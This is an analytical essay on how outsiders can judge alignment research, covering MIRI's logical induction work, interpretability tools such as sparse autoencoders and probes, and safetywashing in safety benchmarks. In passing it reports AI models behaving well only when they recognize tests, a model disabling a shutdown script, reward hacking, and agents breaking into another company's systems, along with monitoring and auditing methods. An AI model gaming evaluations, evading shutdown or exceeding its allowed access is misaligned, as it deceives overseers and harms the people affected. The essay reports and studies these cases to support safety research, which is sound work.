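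MIRI drew a comparison with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move doesn't follow from the position the way one step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program, which would search the tree of all continuations and work backward from the endings. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can see from the description what their shortcuts should approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description for intelligent behavior in general. It believed that such a theory had to come before advanced AI, and that people who built advanced AI without it would be likely to make dangerous mistakes.

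### Putting odds on mathematics

One of the agenda's topics was logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved yet. Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin toss but badly for a claim such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7." One of its rules is that

$$\text{if } A \text{ implies } B, \text{ then } P(A) \le P(B)$$

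If the digit is a 7, then in standard logic every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is. Someone who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it. In effect, the theory assumes that people already know every mathematical fact. An AI system wouldn't know them all, and it would face this uncertainty whenever it tried to predict what complicated software would do.

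*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is MIRI's best-known answer. It treats each mathematical claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles the value of some shares. The reasoner counts as a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount of money. The definition covers only traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably fast.

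Suppose a reasoner prices the claim "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells one share each time collects 30 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. That profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. Its price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

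Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard. They also proved that any reasoner that meets it is well calibrated and has many other properties that people had wanted, some of them since 1950. But they called the algorithm "ultimately impractical." It wastes computing power, and its guarantees mostly describe what happens after a very long or unlimited time.

### The 2016 review

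Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found it especially hard to judge whether MIRI was making progress. In 2016 it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work and received five results, four of them written up as papers. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) assessed the papers. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. It presented the result to Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, a member of the funder's staff, and only they reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda as a whole.

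The first of the funder's two conclusions was that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. The reviewers mostly found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive, and the funder compared the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The comparison doesn't cover MIRI's other work. The funder had asked MIRI to choose the reviewed work partly to show what newer staff could do.

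Second, the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the funder could support. The funder was less sure of this, but its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The funder gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it made a grant at all because its own assessment might be wrong, few other funders would support such unusual work, and MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail.

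The advisers had their own views about how to do alignment research. MIRI (2016) notes that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out research problems closer to ordinary machine learning. Their doubts about MIRI's relevance may have been correct, but they had put their own effort into a different approach. Christiano was the most optimistic of the four. The funder thought this might be because he had considered the subject longest, but he had also worked with MIRI on earlier papers.

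### MIRI's reply

MIRI called the criticisms reasonable but said reviewers had missed how two of the papers fitted together. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. One paper gave a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, such as how often a digit appears. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction.

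One adviser thought good research in this area would look more like a recent fix for overconfidence in a popular machine learning method. Soares replied that such work was valuable but other researchers would do it without MIRI. He also agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not run on formal logic. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner with limited time to think.

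Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought aligning a very capable system would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first.

### Forecasting the reviewers

Before the reviews, the funder asked Soares to predict them, and he gave probabilities. The table shows his forecasts for the outside reviewers.

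| Subject of the paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between claims | 20% | 60% | 20% | One liked the general area but not the problem; the other was not very impressed |
| Learning patterns from delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found problems in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
| Approximate answers to hard computations | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
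| Theorem-proving software that reasons about itself | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

Soares's clearest miss was the theorem-proving paper. He gave it a 10% chance of a good review, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. But if the four forecasts were independent, the chance of at least one good result was

$$1 - 0.80 \times 0.92 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 \approx 50\%$$

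So one success among the four was no surprise, even though he had not expected it from that paper.

Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer wrote that the second paper's proofs, as they stood, did not establish its results, though the proofs could probably be repaired. MIRI then published clarifications. However, Soares had correctly predicted complaints that the paper ignored obvious simplifications.

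The published outcomes fit his categories only roughly. The reviewers wrote comments instead of grades, and a review from someone who dislikes a paper's problem but likes its field could count as middling or bad. It is also unclear whether "20% good" meant that one reviewer in five would judge the paper good or that the paper had a one-in-five chance of being judged good overall. A Brier score for these forecasts would mostly depend on how the scorer settled such questions.

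The forecasts suggest that Soares understood fairly well how outsiders saw his institute's work, but they are weak evidence of whether the work was good. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. If that is true, the reviews were nearly worthless as evidence. But then a bad review could never count against MIRI, so the funder needed to know what would. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

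### One strong review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, renewing its support sooner than it had expected. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy said this researcher was interested in AI safety and generally considered outstanding in the machine learning community. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

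The new grant was $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million that the funder had refused to give the year before. The funder wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. One enthusiastic review from a well-qualified person can support that claim even if a dozen others disagree. The same review would be poor evidence that the research was probably valuable, because a funder who keeps asking reviewers will eventually find one who likes the work.

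This reviewer had also read a stronger result than the outside reviewers saw in 2016. But the funder's announcement doesn't name the reviewer or explain what the reviewer found so good, so other outsiders had to take the most important evidence on trust.

### What MIRI gave up, and when

In 2017 MIRI shifted much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept private. It was looking for a way to build AI that would not rely on the usual training methods of machine learning and would be easier to align. MIRI (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed." Soares, the institute's director, did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders often can't tell these explanations apart either.

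The 2020 statement did not assess agent foundations, which continued alongside the newer work. MIRI's researchers published, for example, a new framework for describing where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, and another for reasoning when all the hypotheses under consideration may be false. But the failure of the newer work counted against one of the beliefs behind MIRI's priorities, that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. The strongest AI systems in 2026 are built with deep learning, and the funder's advisers had expected agent foundations to help least in that case.

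In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI came closer to judging agent foundations itself. It wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was required, "including at MIRI." This is a demanding standard, since a program can advance steadily and still be too slow. MIRI added that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave and its members would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

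A reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) raised a good objection to MIRI's decision to stop supporting agent foundations researchers. MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and the point of a halt would be to use the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI would stop supporting people who worked on these problems if it still thought the problems needed solving. The decision is weak evidence about the quality of the research, because it may only mean that MIRI's leaders no longer expected the research to pay off in time. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen has since announced a group of five at another organization, including Demski and Scott Garrabrant, that will continue in the same spirit.

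### Applying the indicators

| Indicator | Agent foundations at the end of 2017 |
|---|---|
| Independent measure | For the proofs, yes; for safer AI, no |
| Recorded predictions | Mainly about the reviews |
| Shrinking gap | No experiments to compare with |
| Robust effects | Not yet testable |
| Tested proxy | No |
| Outside use | Little |
| Exit condition | None public from MIRI; a loose one from its funder |

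The missing measure is the most serious problem. Anyone with the right training can check whether a theorem is true, but not whether it makes AI safer. Even within the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. Several other rows are almost no help to a judge, because nobody could have tested those indicators yet. A judge who uses this table will end up with an estimate close to the base rate for ambitious theoretical programs, which is itself uncertain.

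Open Philanthropy set the exit condition in 2016, when it said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The 2017 review provided at least part of that case. By 2020, Open Philanthropy was contributing $4.38 million in a year, while MIRI kept most of its research private. Outside judges can't apply any of the seven indicators to that private research.

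### Deep or unproductive

A commenter on the 2024 update argued that conceptual progress rarely looks steady from outside. To most people it looks like someone "doing some weird thing over there" until a finished work makes the progress clear, as happened with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Before the 2016 reviews, Yudkowsky had said he expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had never struggled with the problem. He thought difficult proofs were more likely a sign that MIRI was still confused.

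Both arguments may be right, but they apply equally well to unproductive research. Most people who pursue strange ideas never become Newton, and most ideas that look obvious are obvious. Dewey was also an unusually patient listener who talked with MIRI's staff many times, yet his employer remained unconvinced. The theorem-proving paper shows how little technical praise can settle about whether research is making progress. Its reviewer admired the work but noted that nobody had tried the method on a realistic problem, and Soares admitted that the follow-up was going slowly.

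Defenders now say that the team's ideas have become basic to the way AI researchers discuss agency. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, gives this claim some support. It begins its technical part with a theorem about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off cooperating. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Christiano and three others had proved it for programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other, but they do cooperate:

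1. Let $\varphi$ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate."
2. If a proof of $\varphi$ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so $\varphi$ is true. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove this "if" statement.
3. Löb's theorem, an older result in logic, says that if arithmetic can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true," it can also prove $\varphi$ itself.
4. So a proof of $\varphi$ exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

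Levine reports that other researchers have since checked proofs of this kind by computer. He also presents logical induction as one way for a program to judge an unfamiliar program before it can prove anything about that program. People outside MIRI are therefore building on its results about ten years later, which is more than the depression-gene studies achieved. But these users are mostly theorists, who would lose little if the work turned out to have no bearing on real AI systems. Shared subject matter is even weaker evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about, a topic on MIRI's 2014 list, but others could have reached this problem independently.

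A funder in 2016 could have learned more by waiting a few months for the paper on logical induction and sending that to the outside reviewers. It could also have tested the reviewers by mixing in old theoretical papers with the names removed, only some of which had later become important. If the reviewers couldn't tell which ones had, their opinions would have been little evidence about MIRI's work. The 2014 agenda listed its open problems by name, so the funder could also have asked MIRI which ones it expected to solve by 2020, and asked independent logicians to judge whether it had.

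## Interpretability of AI models

Unlike MIRI's theorists, interpretability researchers study AI models that people already use, and try to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. They can run experiments, so an outside judge can look at the results.

A language model is a neural network, a system of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network produces good text. No programmer writes these numbers, so a model's makers can't look up the reason for an answer as they could in ordinary software. The most ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole network. According to a review of the field by Arb Research, they hope that something like a circuit diagram would let them predict what a model will do in new situations and check with high confidence whether it is safe. Watching a model's behavior may not be enough, since it might behave well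 only during tests.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers. Each position in the list is called a neuron. A few neurons stand for a single concept, as researchers once hoped all of them would, but most respond to a mix of unrelated things. This is because the model stores concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that superposition lets a model store more concepts than it has neurons.

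A model with only two neurons could store three concepts by giving each its own direction, such as (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. B and C change the first neuron by the same amount, so nobody could tell from that neuron alone which of the two is present.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
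2. The autoencoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list. In one Google DeepMind experiment with Gemma, the longer list had about 131,000 entries, called features, or 37 times as many as the original.
3. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so for any given word nearly all of them stay at zero.
4. The autoencoder rebuilds the original activations from the few features that are active, and training makes the copy as accurate as possible.
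5. People read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge." With millions of features, another AI model usually does the labeling.

In a simple version, training minimizes

$$\left\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is (zero or more), and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the two-neuron model's activations are (−1, 1.74). That is exactly 2B. It is also A + 3B + C, because the three directions add up to zero. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the features add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favors the first.

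The method depends on the program's basic assumption that the model stores each concept as a direction, combines concepts by adding their directions, and uses only a few concepts at a time. If this assumption is wrong for some concepts, the autoencoder will still produce a list of features, because it is trained to produce one regardless.

Early evidence suggested that the features were real. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, they had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

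### Tests against simpler methods

For a while, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with few features. Nobody had measured how much a better score on this proxy helped with anything else. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to measure this. They chose the task of detecting users who ask a model for something harmful, because other people cared about it and sparse autoencoders ought to be good at it.

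The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using examples they labeled harmful or harmless. The team expected the probe to do well on requests like those examples, but thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar requests because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

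The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B and tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying, and the team left two of the six jailbreaks out of training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model to put the text of a dangerous request in capital letters.

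The linear probe would rank a random harmful request from the unfamiliar set above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's copy of the activations than on the originals, so the copy had lost some of the relevant information.

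Smith and colleagues found one good use for the features. In an early version of their training data, only the harmless requests included questions, and a feature that responded to question marks revealed this. They fixed the data, which helped the linear probe too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for flaws in data and got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that they repeatedly believed promising results for sparse autoencoders, then looked harder for a strong baseline and found that the advantage disappeared.

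These results are more convincing because the Google DeepMind team that published them had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and would have gained from a success. The team also gave the method a fair chance by retraining the autoencoders on more suitable text. They concluded that the field had probably overinvested in the method, though they didn't call it useless.

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling a model's answers, including steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs. Models had to follow an instruction while also working in a given concept. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. A zero on any of these made the whole score zero, so a model that only repeated "Golden Gate Bridge" scored zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best,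 fine-tuning (further training) came second, and steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute, on the same benchmark when researchers used labeled examples to choose and name the features. So some of the poor result came from picking the wrong features. But sparse autoencoders were appealing because they would find concepts nobody had thought to label, and this fix requires someone to name the concept first.

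The most worrying experiment for the method came in early 2025, when Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had set at random, so the models had learned nothing. In automatic labeling tests, the resulting features scored about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network usually produces similar activations for similar text, so a feature may respond to legal documents merely because they resemble each other. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. The Golden Gate experiment is better evidence, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote.

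In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

### Guzey's verdict and what came after

In 2023 Alexey Guzey, a writer outside the field, published *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*. He had thought for years that alignment research was getting nowhere. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, changed his mind. He called it "the biggest reason why I think the field is finally becoming real."

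Guzey thought the key problem was how to evaluate AI systems when people can't tell whether the systems' answers are right. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a model "knows" without giving it any correct answers. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no." Then they trained a probe on the model's activations to give each version a probability of being true, $p_{yes}$ and $p_{no}$. The probe never saw the right answers. Training only minimized

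$$(p_{yes} + p_{no} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{yes},\, p_{no})^2$$

The first part of the total is small when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to about 1, as they should. The second is small when the probe is confident. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 both times, the total is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's accuracy was on average about 4 percentage points higher than that of the models' own answers.

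But many other things satisfy the same formula. A probe could output "yes" for every question that mentions an animal and "no" for the rest. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its total would be zero, even though its outputs didn't depend on which answers were right. In December 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this in general and showed that it happens in practice. When they added "banana" to some questions and "shed" to others at random, the probe often learned to distinguish those two words. When they added the opinion of a fictional person, Alice, it tended to learn her opinion instead of the correct answer. They concluded that the method finds whatever stands out most in the activations, which in the original experiments was often the right answer.

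Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also reported in 2023 that such probes could fail on a change as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. A later technique for filtering out distractions made the probes more reliable, but its inventors said it still could not distinguish a model's own knowledge from beliefs it represents as someone else's.

Guzey wrote that this method probably wouldn't solve alignment and that he didn't know whether the field was turning into chemistry yet. He was also right that extracting the knowledge in a model without using labels is an important problem, and researchers have since made progress on it by other means. But he mistakenly treated one recent result from one group as proof that the approach worked. His historical parallels (chemistry, powered flight and neural networks) were all fields that had eventually succeeded, so he couldn't learn from them how often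 such fields fail.

An outside judge could have noticed the gap without checking the mathematics. The paper showed that the probe often found the truth when the truth was easy to find, so the judge could have asked what the probe found when something else was easier. Farquhar tested this with added words, much as LIGO tested its physicists with planted signals, and adding the words took almost no effort.

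### What the tools have found in real models

The best-known practical success used a much simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of such behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them.

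Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations found by comparing how it processed two contrasting prompts. They subtracted the direction linked to being tested and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. Changing activations can also disturb a model in other ways, which may account for some of the increase. But the experiment gave the company a good reason to distrust the original 0%, and it could not have found that reason by reading the test results alone. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this job, despite all the research on them.

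Researchers have also found new ways to read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model, one to turn a list of activations into a written description and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they contained signs that the model was treating some situations as tests, though this never appeared in its written output. Investigators using the tool also did better than those using other methods at finding a fault that researchers had planted in a model.

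Anyone can read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of a model's activations, whereas Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* concedes that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of a sparse autoencoder. This makes the descriptions useful to an outside judge but also risky, because a fluent explanation is easy to believe. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations, and researchers had learned little about sparse autoencoders from the same kind of proxy. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the descriptions can contain false claims, so auditors need to confirm them by other means. Fraser-Taliente's team did so for their main cases.

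Two other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that become active when the model is working with a concept it has not written down. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reports that probes can detect when a model is cheating to get a high score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its result needs independent confirmation.

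The use of interpretability outside research has been uneven. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), two long reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems do not mention anyone examining the model's internal activity. Anthropic, by contrast, now uses interpretability to investigate incidents involving its own models.

### Correction or lowered goal

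Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, picks a task on today's models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team calls this "pragmatic interpretability."

In one experiment, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

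The team wrote that in the first six months after Anthropic's main 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, it had not learned much about whether autoencoders could make models understandable. It had made the autoencoders' copies of model activations more accurate, but couldn't say how accurate they had to be. It said it had learned far more from working on practical tasks.

Critics think the new approach rewards the wrong thing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if interpretability has to beat easier methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep whichever method performs best and stop trying to understand models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. This argument is no stronger here than it was when MIRI's defenders made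 it.

Protein structure prediction is a better comparison. A funder who demanded quick results during the field's plateau might have stopped the work on contact prediction, even though researchers had good reason to think that better contact predictions would lead to better predictions of protein shapes. Interpretability researchers had no similar reason to think that a sparse autoencoder that reconstructed a model's activations more accurately would be more useful, so they were right to switch to practical tests.

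The field's goal did get smaller, though. Reverse engineering was supposed to let people say with high confidence that a model has no hidden faults. A probe or a steering vector can reveal a fault, but it may miss one that nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind says that near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach, though it can't rule out that more time and money would get there. In Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda, the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead." This candor meets Lakatos's standard, which requires only that scientists not hide a program's poor record.

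Not everyone has left. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a directory of alignment research, puts the number of people working on it full time at 100 to 200, and *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026. But on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons differ from Nanda's. He mainly argues that the need has become urgent and puts much less emphasis on disappointment with the old approach, so his announcement only partly supports Nanda's diagnosis.

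### The 2027 target

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, one of the few dated targets in alignment research. In the same essay he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). An outside judge should therefore treat 2027 as the company's goal and the later dates as its chief executive's expectation.

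Anthropic had not reached the target by early December 2026. Its tools had found real problems, but it had not published what share of problems they catch. The task has also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so more of what auditors need to see is in the activations. When the team announced its new priorities, it did not say that reliable detection was a year away, as it might have if it had thought so. Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target if "by 2027" means the start of the year. There is still time if it means the end, but no published result suggests that the field is close.

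Scoring the target will be difficult even then, because nobody can count undetected problems. Researchers can plant faults in a model and test how many of them auditors detect, but they need to plant many. If auditors found 8 of 10 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so they could not yet claim to detect "most." The planted faults would also have to resemble naturally occurring ones.

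False alarms matter as well. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 sessions, of which 20 involve hidden misbehavior. If it catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Some people would call that reliable detection, but the staff who check the alarms might not. Anthropic could settle the question in advance by publishing the detection and false alarm rates that would count as success and letting outsiders choose the faults.

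## Alignment training and auditing

Developers train models to behave well without waiting for interpretability researchers to explain how the models work. This training clearly improves the models' test scores, but it is hard for an outside judge to work out what those scores show about alignment.

### Learning from people's choices

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a model that has already learned to produce text:

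1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score.
4. The developers adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

In the usual version, if answers A and B score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

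$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person would choose A is 73%. The scores only predict what people would choose. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the method assumes raters can recognize a good answer and the reward model accurately reflects their preferences. A rater who can't tell that a confident medical answer is wrong will reward it. Some developers replace or supplement the raters with an AI model that follows written principles, which is cheaper but depends on that model's judgment.

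Better behavior on tests is a proxy for alignment. The goal is for a model to also behave well in situations nobody has tested, including ones where it could do serious harm.

### Scores that rise anyway

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether better scores on safety tests reflected safety research or just more capable models. They took 26 chat models and combined each one's results on 12 ordinary tests, such as math and reading, into a single capability score. They chose the combination along which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in their results. Then they compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

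$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $m$ is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
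| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores tracked general capability about as closely as math scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, track each other. The correlation between those math scores is 81.5%. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety.

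The Brier score has the same problem. It correlated 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, while a measure of calibration alone correlated only 20.1%. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as a sign that its model was more honest about its uncertainty, when the model had only become more accurate.

Safety training could explain these correlations, since companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most of it. But Ren and colleagues found similar correlations in base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chat models (69.7% for TruthfulQA), so safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation.

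An improvement can still be valuable when scores on the test correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever the cause. But a funder who wants to know whether safety research is working needs a baseline, such as equally capable models trained without the new technique. The sycophancy result was more informative than the high correlations because more capable models did worse on that test, so an improvement would have been hard to explain by capability alone. The models are now old and the exact figures may no longer hold, but anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation.

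### Alignment research or product research

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that much of what the leading companies called alignment research mainly made their models more capable. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web. Its developers justified it partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up should be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI.

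Ngo makes a similar argument about human feedback. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if it had learned only from good example conversations. Ngo thinks this is undercut by a comparison in which raters preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with human feedback to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned from example answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the researcher Beth Barnes noted, the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who judged it.

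Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, replied that alignment research will inevitably make products more valuable, because many of their most visible faults are alignment faults. He thought Ngo had not weighed the benefits carefully enough, since without this research today's models might do more damage or be nearly useless for tasks whose results are hard to check. Marks also defended starting with simple methods, because researchers who skip them can't tell whether a more complicated method works because of its new parts.

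An outside judge who counts only published results will undervalue researchers who withhold some of their findings. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, raised this problem. In early 2023 his group noticed several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble finding funding.

Other commenters in the discussion pointed out that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had welcomed a follow-up paper on human feedback because it measured how the method breaks down when developers push it too far. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking the research had been a reasonable bet at the time.

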